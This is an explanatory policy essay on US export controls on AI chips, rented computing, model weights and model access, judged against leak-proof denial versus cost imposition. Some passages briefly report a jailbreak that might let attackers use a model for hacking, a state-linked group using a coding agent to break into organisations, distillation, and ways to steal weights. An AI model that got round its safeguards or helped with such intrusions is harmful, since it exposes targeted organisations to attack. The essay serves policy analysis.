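# Cost and delay versus leak-proof denial as the goal of layered AI controls

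## The US controls on AI chips, computing and models, and their stated aims

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make those chips. It has since tightened some of these restrictions, loosened others, and tried to add limits on rented computing power, on the export of finished AI models and on the help that Americans may give to Chinese chipmakers. Each kind of control is a layer, and each way around the layers, such as smuggling chips, renting them in a third country or making them in China, is a route. Whether the layers work depends a good deal on what they are meant to achieve, and the officials who built them have not been consistent about that.

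### Why AI development needs so many chips

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Frontier models are among the most capable of their day and usually among those that took the most computing to train.

The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. US officials once proposed to control the weights of models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would take about 8,000 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them would take nearly ten months, and a hundred thousand about a month. A developer with fewer chips can still train such a model but will finish later,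 or it can train a smaller one. After training, the developer also needs chips to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

Thousands of chips share one training run and must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, so performance depends on the links between them as well as on each chip's processing speed. Each chip must also draw data from memory fast enough to keep busy. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts conventional memory at about 25 gigabytes a second and the stacked kind, known as high-bandwidth memory, at about 3,350. American regulators have targeted processing speed, links and memory at different times.

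Few companies can supply AI chips or the memory and equipment needed to make them. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, shared the whole market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023. ASML of the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Controls looked feasible because all of these companies are based in the United States or in countries friendly to it.

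### Licences and the measure of a chip

US law covers exports from the United States, re-exports of the same goods from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which goods change hands within one country. It also covers many chips that never enter the United States, because the "foreign direct product" rules extend to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment.

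An export licence is the government's permission for a particular sale. Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips* says the licence requirement amounts to a government veto over the transaction. How officials use the veto depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application without that presumption.

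US officials use total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Analysts often measure a mixed stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing capacity.

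### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The series began on 7 October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences. The rule required a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips to or within China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. A chip was controlled if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for its links to other chips. These thresholds covered Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the H800 and A800, which had the same processing power but slower links, so it could keep selling to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the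 H800 for its language model.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test of link speed. It kept the processing-power threshold of 4,800, above which any data-centre chip needed a licence, and extended controls to chips rated as low as 1,600 if they packed a lot of processing into a small area, since buyers could otherwise use more of these weaker chips to get the same computing power. The new rules covered the H800 and A800. They also covered sales to some 40 more countries, because chips sold legally there might be sent on to China, and sales anywhere to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power than the H100 but fast memory, making it better suited to inference than training.

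The next round of controls came in December 2024, when the Bureau barred sales to China of high-bandwidth memory from the HBM2E generation onwards. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, still depended on this memory. The Bureau also extended American jurisdiction over chipmaking tools built abroad, added 140 firms to its blacklist (the Entity List), and told exporters which warning signs they had to check for before a sale.

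In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious of these rules, the AI Diffusion Rule. It was a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from getting chips and computing power through third countries. The United States and 18 close partners would have needed no licence. Most other countries would have received chips through approved data centres, with a cap on each company's total computing power in each country. Licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it.

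The withdrawal let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year before the Commerce Department acknowledged it in May 2026, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that wants tighter controls. Under the department's guidance, as Thubron describes it in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, a seller needs a licence whenever the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in a restricted country, wherever the buyer itself is.

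In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. By August it had approved sales, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with the government taking 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. It has the H100's processing power with more and faster memory, and FDD says it is six times as powerful as the other American chips available to Chinese buyers.

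The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, turned the announcement into law. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the Bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions are elaborate:

- The exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
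- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Applications to re-export an H200 from Singapore to China, or to supply one to a Chinese company for a data centre in Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the ceiling. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 56,000.

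Few H200s have gone to China under the new policy. A Commerce official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had sold none, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In April the two governments still disagreed on the conditions of sale, according to the Reuters report in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a congressional hearing that "a small quantity of chips" had gone to China and Hong Kong, very few compared with the number his agency had licensed. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that approvals early in the year covered nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips.

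### The other layers

Chips are the oldest and most developed layer of the controls. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted Chinese access to rented computing through cloud services abroad, but it was withdrawn, and the status of such access stayed largely unsettled until a rule of November 2026. The withdrawn rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models (models whose developers do not publish the weights) above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The controls also cover people. Since October 2022, the Bureau has required Americans to hold a licence before they support advanced chip production in China, and the government also screens visa applicants in sensitive fields.

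### What officials said the controls were for

Three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of doctrine. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had until then used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A rival that obtains some chips shortens that lead but doesn't necessarily end it. Sullivan also said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries", citing the sanctions on Russia, which by his account had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

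The legal grounds for the October rule were narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision making and human rights abuses, and in the rule itself the Bureau wrote of limiting China's ability to obtain advanced chips. Neither text sets a number of years by which China should trail. The grounds matter because a shortage that holds back a frontier training run may do little against a weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred chips. FDD argues that even small shipments of the H200 could go straight to military use.

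Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, used much harder language. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she told the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023, as Martin reported in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023). She added that if a company redesigned a chip to slip under a threshold and the chip still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Yet she also spoke of a lead in that speech, saying that the United States was "a couple of years ahead" and could not let China catch up, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023). Nine days later she told Reuters, in an interview carried in Cyprus Mail's *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (2023), that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", most of which would serve commercial purposes. She made an exception for the most powerful chips, which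 would let China "train their frontier models".

Within fifteen months the stated aim had gone from keeping the longest possible lead to denying a capability outright, though no one announced the change. The aim then changed again. CSIS reads the December 2024 memory ban as an attempt to keep China at least two generations behind, which is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had said was over. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service described the purpose of the controls as sustaining the American lead while "slowing" China's development of competing capabilities.

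Under Trump the sliding scale has returned more or less openly. In July 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the H20 sales by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In the H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, a far more modest aim than the largest possible lead. The policy also has commercial aims. Trump said it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's client note *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in the Bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".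 The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reasonably asks what end state the controls are now supposed to bring about.

### Two standards

The shifting language reflects two standards for judging whether controls succeed. Under leak-proof denial, they succeed only if the rival cannot get the controlled thing by any route. Under cost imposition, they succeed to the extent that they add time, money or risk to what the rival must do. Raimondo's "Period" implies leak-proof denial, while Sullivan's goal of a lead fits cost imposition much better, since every month or dollar added to the rival's task helps lengthen that lead.

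The same evidence can count for or against the controls, depending on whether they are meant to raise costs or to deny access completely. A Washington Post correspondent asked for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the Huaqiangbei electronics market in Shenzhen, and after a few calls a trader offered a server with eight B300s. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that several sellers asked $3 million to $3.4 million, against roughly $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. By the standard of leak-proof denial, the controls have failed, because anyone with the money can buy the chips in Shenzhen. The higher price counts in their favor if the goal is to impose costs, but that judgment also depends on how many such servers the traders can deliver.

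## Judging controls by whether any route stays open

By the standard of leak-proof denial, the server on sale in Shenzhen is a defeat for the chip rules. The weakest-link criticism goes further and counts the server as a defeat for the whole set of controls, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The rival needs only one route.
2. It will look for the easiest one and find it.
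3. At least one route is open.
4. So the controls fail, however strong the other layers are.

Some route is almost certainly open, and a large state with money and patience will probably find the easiest one. But that route may have limited capacity, and a rival that needs more than the route can carry will have to use harder ones too.

The argument that a rival "needs only one" route rests on the unstated premise that one leak amounts to total failure. One route is enough to get a chip, but it may not be enough to get what the rival wants. That depends on how much of the controlled item the rival wants and whether it can make more from a single example.

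### Three ways of adding up effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer brought the weakest link into economic theory in a 1983 paper on public goods, which everyone in a community shares once they are provided. He pointed out that people's contributions to a public good can combine in ways other than the simple sum economists had usually assumed. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells his main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so everyone has only as much protection as the least diligent neighbour provides.

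In his correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) writes this rule as X = min x<sub>i</sub>, where x<sub>i</sub> is inhabitant i's contribution and X is the amount the community gets. X is the total of the contributions under the ordinary summation rule and the largest contribution under the best-shot rule, which suits cases where one person's success wins the prize for everybody.

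The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security and illustrated them with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on the combined labour of its builders, their efforts add up. If the wall is uneven, what matters is its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one counts. Suppose that three builders contribute 4, 3 and 1 units of effort, and that one of them then adds a unit:

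| Rule | Protection from 4, 3 and 1 | If the strongest adds 1 | If the weakest adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (the minimum) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summation (the total) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Best shot (the maximum) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Under the weakest-link rule, effort spent on any part but the weakest is wasted. If export controls worked this way, the United States would have gained nothing by barring sales of high-bandwidth memory while smuggling stayed easy. Varian also shows that reliability under this rule depends on the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. For export controls, that would be the partner country with the least to gain from enforcing them.

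But only some of the layers are like stretches of one sea wall. A rival can choose between smuggling chips, renting them abroad and making them at home. It needs both chips and skilled engineers to train a frontier model, however, so a control on engineers still works when chips get through. Brooks raises a related objection to the island example itself. An islander can build a dyke around his whole plot, including the inland boundary, and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. In Brooks's geometry, this costs him one and a half times as much as the coastal dyke. Similarly, an AI developer can guard its weights however many chips reach its rivals.

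### Chips add up, files multiply

A rival's chips follow the summation rule, because its stock is the total of what it has smuggled, rented, bought legally and made. The Shenzhen server holds eight B300s, each equivalent to 3.5 H100s by TPP, for a total of about 28. At the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, it would need nearly 300 years to perform 10^26 operations. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000. If those are H100s, the rival would have to buy between about 360 and 3,600 such servers and link them. One purchase shows that a route exists, but judging whether it can carry that many servers requires data on smuggled volumes.

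Weights are different because a thief with one copy can make as many as he likes. The weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and so fit on an ordinary disk. Since one successful theft is worth as much as a hundred, the best-shot rule applies to the thief, while the defender faces the weakest-link rule and has to stop every attempt.

Suppose the rival makes ten attempts and the defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. If every attempt is a shipment of 1,000 chips, an average of 500 chips out of 10,000 arrive. If every attempt is aimed at the same file, the rival has a 40 percent chance of getting it. With fifty attempts, the average share of chips that gets through is still 5 percent, but the chance that the rival gets the file rises to 92 percent. This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, which makes the chip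 controls look more effective than they are. A smuggler who finds a good route will use it again, and the share that gets through can grow well beyond 5 percent until someone closes the route.

The two kinds of leak are also worse together. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on only a few. Eight smuggled chips are useless for training a frontier model but might be enough to run a stolen one. The thief would still need many more chips to serve millions of users or keep thousands of copies running, so a chip shortage limits how the stolen model can be used but doesn't prevent the theft.

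Know-how falls between chips and files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways an adversary might obtain the techniques behind AI progress. These techniques are scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND considers them far harder to contain than weights. Like a file, know-how can be copied without its owner losing it, and nobody can take back what one engineer has explained to another. But it spreads more slowly than a file. An engineer who changes employers takes mainly what he has worked on himself, he has to teach it to his new colleagues, and they need chips to use it. Visa screening and limits on who may work for whom can slow that process even when they don't stop it.

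### Who needs near-complete coverage

Some people do need leak-proof denial, or something close to it, including those who want governments to be able to halt AI development altogether. They fear a model that could cause a catastrophe or help someone build another model that would. A lead over a rival does not solve their problem, because it matters little to them whether such a model appears in California or Shenzhen, or whether its developer comes first or fifth.

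Barnett wants to keep the option of a halt open and describes what a halt would require, building on a draft international agreement that Aaron Scher and others published in 2025. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. They would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, fit the hardware with mechanisms to detect prohibited training, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that undermined the limit, such as work on more efficient training, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models. Barnett argues that the scheme has to be global because a catastrophically dangerous model threatens everyone wherever it is built, and because states will not hold back for long unless they are confident that their rivals are doing the same.

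*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with three parts: limits built into the hardware, a system for tracking chips and their users, and legal controls on production and export. The goal is to make dangerous training technically infeasible as well as illegal. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the parts to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse without any one of them, so they apply the weakest-link rule to their own design.

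Even these schemes do not depend on finding every chip. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a small number of states that refuse to take part. The danger begins when there are enough untracked chips for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method based on the same idea. A data centre would account for what its chips had been doing, let inspectors check the account, and then show that the unexplained hours were too few for a violation. A halt can therefore tolerate leaks up to a threshold, and below it chips add up as usual.

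The threshold may be low, however. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as one ceiling. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would reach it in about nine and a half months, so a single covert site of that size would defeat the agreement. The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, so a job that takes 1,000 chips today would take between about 17 and 330 a year from now. He concedes that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were ever enough.

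Developers can also split a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to do this. Inspectors might then have to watch even fairly small data centres. Most of the verification methods they describe need years of further research, and Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept such intrusive inspection today.

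Export controls play a modest part in these plans. Scher and Thiergart observe that fewer governments have to join an agreement if fewer hold large numbers of chips. They also suggest that the United States might not need a treaty, at least in the short term, if strong chip controls and very strong protection of weights preserved its lead. It could then regulate frontier development at home without worrying that the same work was going on elsewhere.

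Leak-proof denial also makes sense outside any treaty when one use can do irreparable harm. Suppose a model could guide a small group through building a biological weapon. Delaying that group by a year would be worthwhile, but the control would still count as a failure if the group then used the weapon. Barnett argues that it is safest to intervene before anyone trains such a model. Ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many machines, and no one yet knows how to prove to another state that all of them have been deleted.

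### Guarding a file against a state

The weights of today's most capable models are the hardest case for judging controls only by cost, since a thief needs to succeed only once. The US government first tried to control these weights with the AI Diffusion Rule. As Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes, the rule's licence requirement did not cover weights that are freely available to the public. That is a large gap by the standard of leak-proof denial, though a licence could do little about a file that anyone can already download. A licence requirement also binds a company that wants to export its weights but does nothing to stop a hacker. Protection against theft depends mainly on the developer's own security.

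RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to state operations with very large resources. It then defined five levels of security, the highest of which should hold against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. No level guarantees that theft is impossible. Moving up the scale raises the resources a thief needs, so even here the practical measure of a defence is how much it requires an attacker to spend in money, time and skill.

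Raising an attacker's costs can protect even something that the owner either keeps or loses, because the attacker may decide that the attempt is not worth making. Varian models this with one defender and one attacker. The defender's cost per unit of effort is c, and the value to the defender of keeping the system safe is v. The attacker's cost per unit of effort is d, and the value to him of breaking in is w. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker still keeps trying. Better security raises d. Suppose that a unit of effort costs each side 1 and that the defender values the weights at 10. An attacker who values them at 5 will stay out, but one who values them at 20 won't unless security more than doubles his costs. The model is very simple,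 but it suggests why a defence that discourages every criminal gang may fail completely against a state that badly wants the weights.

Stopping such a state is expensive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built sites with one-way data links, designed to meet the highest security level. The operator has to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

Even perfect protection of American weights wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from training a similar model of its own. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in taking over a simulated corporate network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities,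 it never achieved the most serious kind of takeover, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. This evidence suggests that perfect protection would preserve an American lead in hacking ability but wouldn't keep that ability out of Chinese hands.

### The Mythos and Fable letter

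In June 2026 the US government tried to control the use of two AI models over the internet, which is harder to control than a file. The models were Mythos 5, the most advanced model of the American developer Anthropic, and Fable 5, a version that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times, quotes the letter. The requirement included "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

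Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that this was new because earlier controls covered weights and source code, whereas Lutnick treated the model itself as the controlled item and access to it as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Lutnick also relied on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify a requirement that covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

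Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the government acted after an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer at present. It said it had aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow, or to make broad ones "very expensive" to produce, and to monitor use so that it could shut down attacks quickly. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would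 have to stop releasing new ones.

The company was defending its product, so its account of how little the jailbreak could do needs independent support. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) offers some, from at least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work and rejected the word "jailbreak". Still, the dispute is an unusually clear clash between the two standards. On Anthropic's account, the government treated one opening as enough reason to close everything, while the company wanted credit for making jailbreaks difficult and costly. Who had the better case depends on how much damage a single successful jailbreak could do, and the government did not publish its evidence on that.

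Remote access is hard to class with either files or chips. A customer sends requests and receives answers but never holds the weights, and the developer can close the account, so access resembles rented computing, which the user has to keep obtaining. Yet a user can do serious harm in a limited period of access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. A user can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it this way. Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. Distillation requires many answers, so limits on each account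 can make it slower and more expensive, but they offer little protection against a single damaging request.

The government soon gave up trying to shut out every foreigner. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the administration lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The nearest thing to completely denying access to a commercial AI model had lasted 18 days, and for most of that time it had denied the model to Americans too.

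### What critics of the chip controls claim

It is not clear that many critics of the chip controls demand perfection, though defenders can easily answer those who do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute, says that export controls "alone will largely fail". It judges them by whether they slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time, and finds the delay insufficient. It acknowledges that the controls have limited the computing available to Chinese companies. But it argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers are learning to get more out of fewer chips, and that countries gain as much from putting AI to use quickly as from building the best model.

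The paper recommends that governments combine limits on computing for training with limits on how people use models and checks on who rents access through the cloud, because getting around all three takes more effort and resources than getting around one or two. This reasoning assumes that the other layers are still worth having when one route stays open.

At times the comment does argue as if the goal were leak-proof denial. It says that "any single point of control will be circumvented" without addressing how much gets past, and it points out that the controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong and cheap model. That release doesn't show how much the controls held DeepSeek back, which depends on when it would have released the model, and what else it could have built, with all the chips it wanted. Officials have encouraged this way of arguing, however. After Gina Raimondo said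 that China could not get these chips, "period", critics could fairly point to a shop in Shenzhen. Conceding that no control is perfect does not answer the more serious objection, which is that the controls add too little time and expense to matter and that better algorithms are eroding even that.

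## Judging controls by the time, money and risk they add

Judging controls by cost imposition means measuring how much money, time and risk they add for a rival, by comparing its best way to reach its goal without controls with the best way left to it under them. An open route matters only if it makes that remaining way cheaper or faster.

### What the buyer pays

A Chinese developer that wants a thousand chips it cannot legally buy will first notice the higher price. A smuggled server costs more than the same machine on the open market because the broker, the shell company that places the order and the people who move the goods all take a share. The premium is the ratio of the smuggled price to the open-market price.

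The developer also loses time. According to FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), smuggled parts arrive in small, irregular batches, often without warranties or updates. A large training run needs thousands of matching chips, so a developer who receives 300 of one type in March and 500 of another in June has to wait for more or build a worse cluster. The lack of support causes further delays after delivery, because the developer can't send a failed chip back to the manufacturer.

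Controls also add risk for smugglers and their buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. A buyer in China has less to fear from American prosecutors, but he may lose a shipment on the way or pay for fake servers, and he will have trouble getting his money back from a smuggler.

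The risk of seizure raises the price of smuggled chips. If officials seize one shipment in five, a buyer has to order 1,250 chips to receive 1,000, so he pays a quarter more for each chip that arrives. A smuggler who bears the loss himself will charge at least that much extra, plus something for the chance of prison. Money can't always make up for lost time, because sometimes nobody can deliver the chips at any price.

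### Safes, passwords and bombers

Safe makers have long judged safes by the delay they add. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its door withstands fifteen minutes of attack with common tools, and TL-30 if it withstands thirty. A burglar with enough time will open either. The owner is buying time for a guard to arrive, which is worth little if there is no guard.

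The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed the same idea under the name "work factor" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They compared the work needed to get around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. A four-letter password has 26<sup>4</sup>, or 456,976, possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the principle is limited because attackers defeat many protections by finding a mistake in them, and it is very hard to estimate how long the search will take. Export controls have the same weakness, since a smuggler who discovers a new trick can suddenly make a route much cheaper.

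In defence writing, a cost-imposing strategy is one that a country chooses partly for what it will make an opponent spend. The usual example is the American bomber force, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to keep paying for air defences along its enormous border. American planners welcomed this spending because air defences did not threaten the United States. The money China spends on getting around chip controls may instead leave it with its own chip industry, a less welcome result for the United States.

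### The case for counting costs

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, argued in the RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls "do not create absolute barriers" but "impose costs that have substantially slowed China's progress". He also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. He reconciled the two claims by comparing chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't build many of them, and each costs more to make.

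American companies spend only a fraction of their computing on training frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can match them on one model by concentrating its chips on it. Heim argues that the chip shortage limits how many developers can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve. He also expected the controls to hurt more as training clusters grew. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which would use more electricity, raising the bill, and be harder to run together.

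James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the controls work despite current smuggling because they "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development". A control lengthens a country's lead only if it burdens the rival more than the country imposing it. If a shortage doubled the price of chips for everyone, American and Chinese developers would both slow down and the lead might not change. In the same article, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another policy group, accepted that no export control regime is completely leakproof and said the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale".

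FDD goes further than the others, arguing that the persistent leaks and black market prove "that export controls bite, not that they fail".

### The cheapest route with enough capacity

An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose that a rival needs 100,000 chips within a year and that the list price is 1 per chip, so that without controls it would pay 100,000. With controls, it has three routes. It can rent up to 60,000 chips abroad at 1.1 each, smuggle up to 30,000 at 1.5, and make as many as it likes at home at 3. (The domestic price covers the extra chips, electricity and engineering needed to match the foreign ones.)

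The rival uses the cheapest route until it is full and then moves to the next. It rents 60,000 chips for 66,000, smuggles 30,000 for 45,000 and makes the last 10,000 at home for 30,000, for a total of 141,000. If the United States now closes the rental route, the rival still smuggles 30,000 but has to make 70,000 at home, and the total rises to 255,000. The rival still gets all its chips through the two remaining routes, but it pays 114,000 more because each of the 60,000 chips it would have rented for 1.1 now costs 3 to make at home. That increase alone is more than the whole purchase would have cost without controls.

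If the rental route had no limit, the rival would rent all 100,000 chips for 110,000 and ignore the other routes. The bill would stay at 110,000 even if the United States caught every smuggler. In this case, the strongest form of the weakest-link criticism is correct.

Many buyers have a fixed budget and can't simply pay more. If the rival can spend 100,000 a year and each route has the same capacity every year, the extra cost turns into delay:

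| Situation | Cost of 100,000 chips in one year | Chips a year on a budget of 100,000 | Years to get 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Unlimited renting at 1.1 | 110,000 | about 91,000 | 1.1 |
| Renting and smuggling, both limited | 141,000 | about 83,000 | 1.2 |
| Renting closed | 255,000 | about 48,000 | 2.1 |

The weakest-link criticism therefore holds if one cheap, fast and low-risk route can carry everything the rival needs, because tightening the others then achieves nothing. If every route is limited, the rival has to use several at once, and narrowing any of them adds to its expense, delay or risk.

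The example overstates the controls' effect in one respect, because it holds the smugglers' prices and capacity fixed. Once renting is no longer possible, the rival's only alternative to a smuggled chip costs 3, so smugglers can charge well over 1.5, and the extra profit will attract more of them. Closing one route therefore makes enforcement on the next more urgent. If smuggling doubled to 60,000 chips at the old price, the bill after the closure would be 210,000 instead of 255,000.

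It also understates the effect of the controls, because it assumes the rival can make any number of chips at home. A rich government might then pay the 255,000 and suffer no delay. But if domestic factories could supply only 20,000 chips a year, closing the rental route would limit the rival to 50,000 a year, however much it paid, and it would need two years. Controls are much more likely to delay a wealthy state by limiting how many chips it can get than by raising their price.

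### Renting chips abroad

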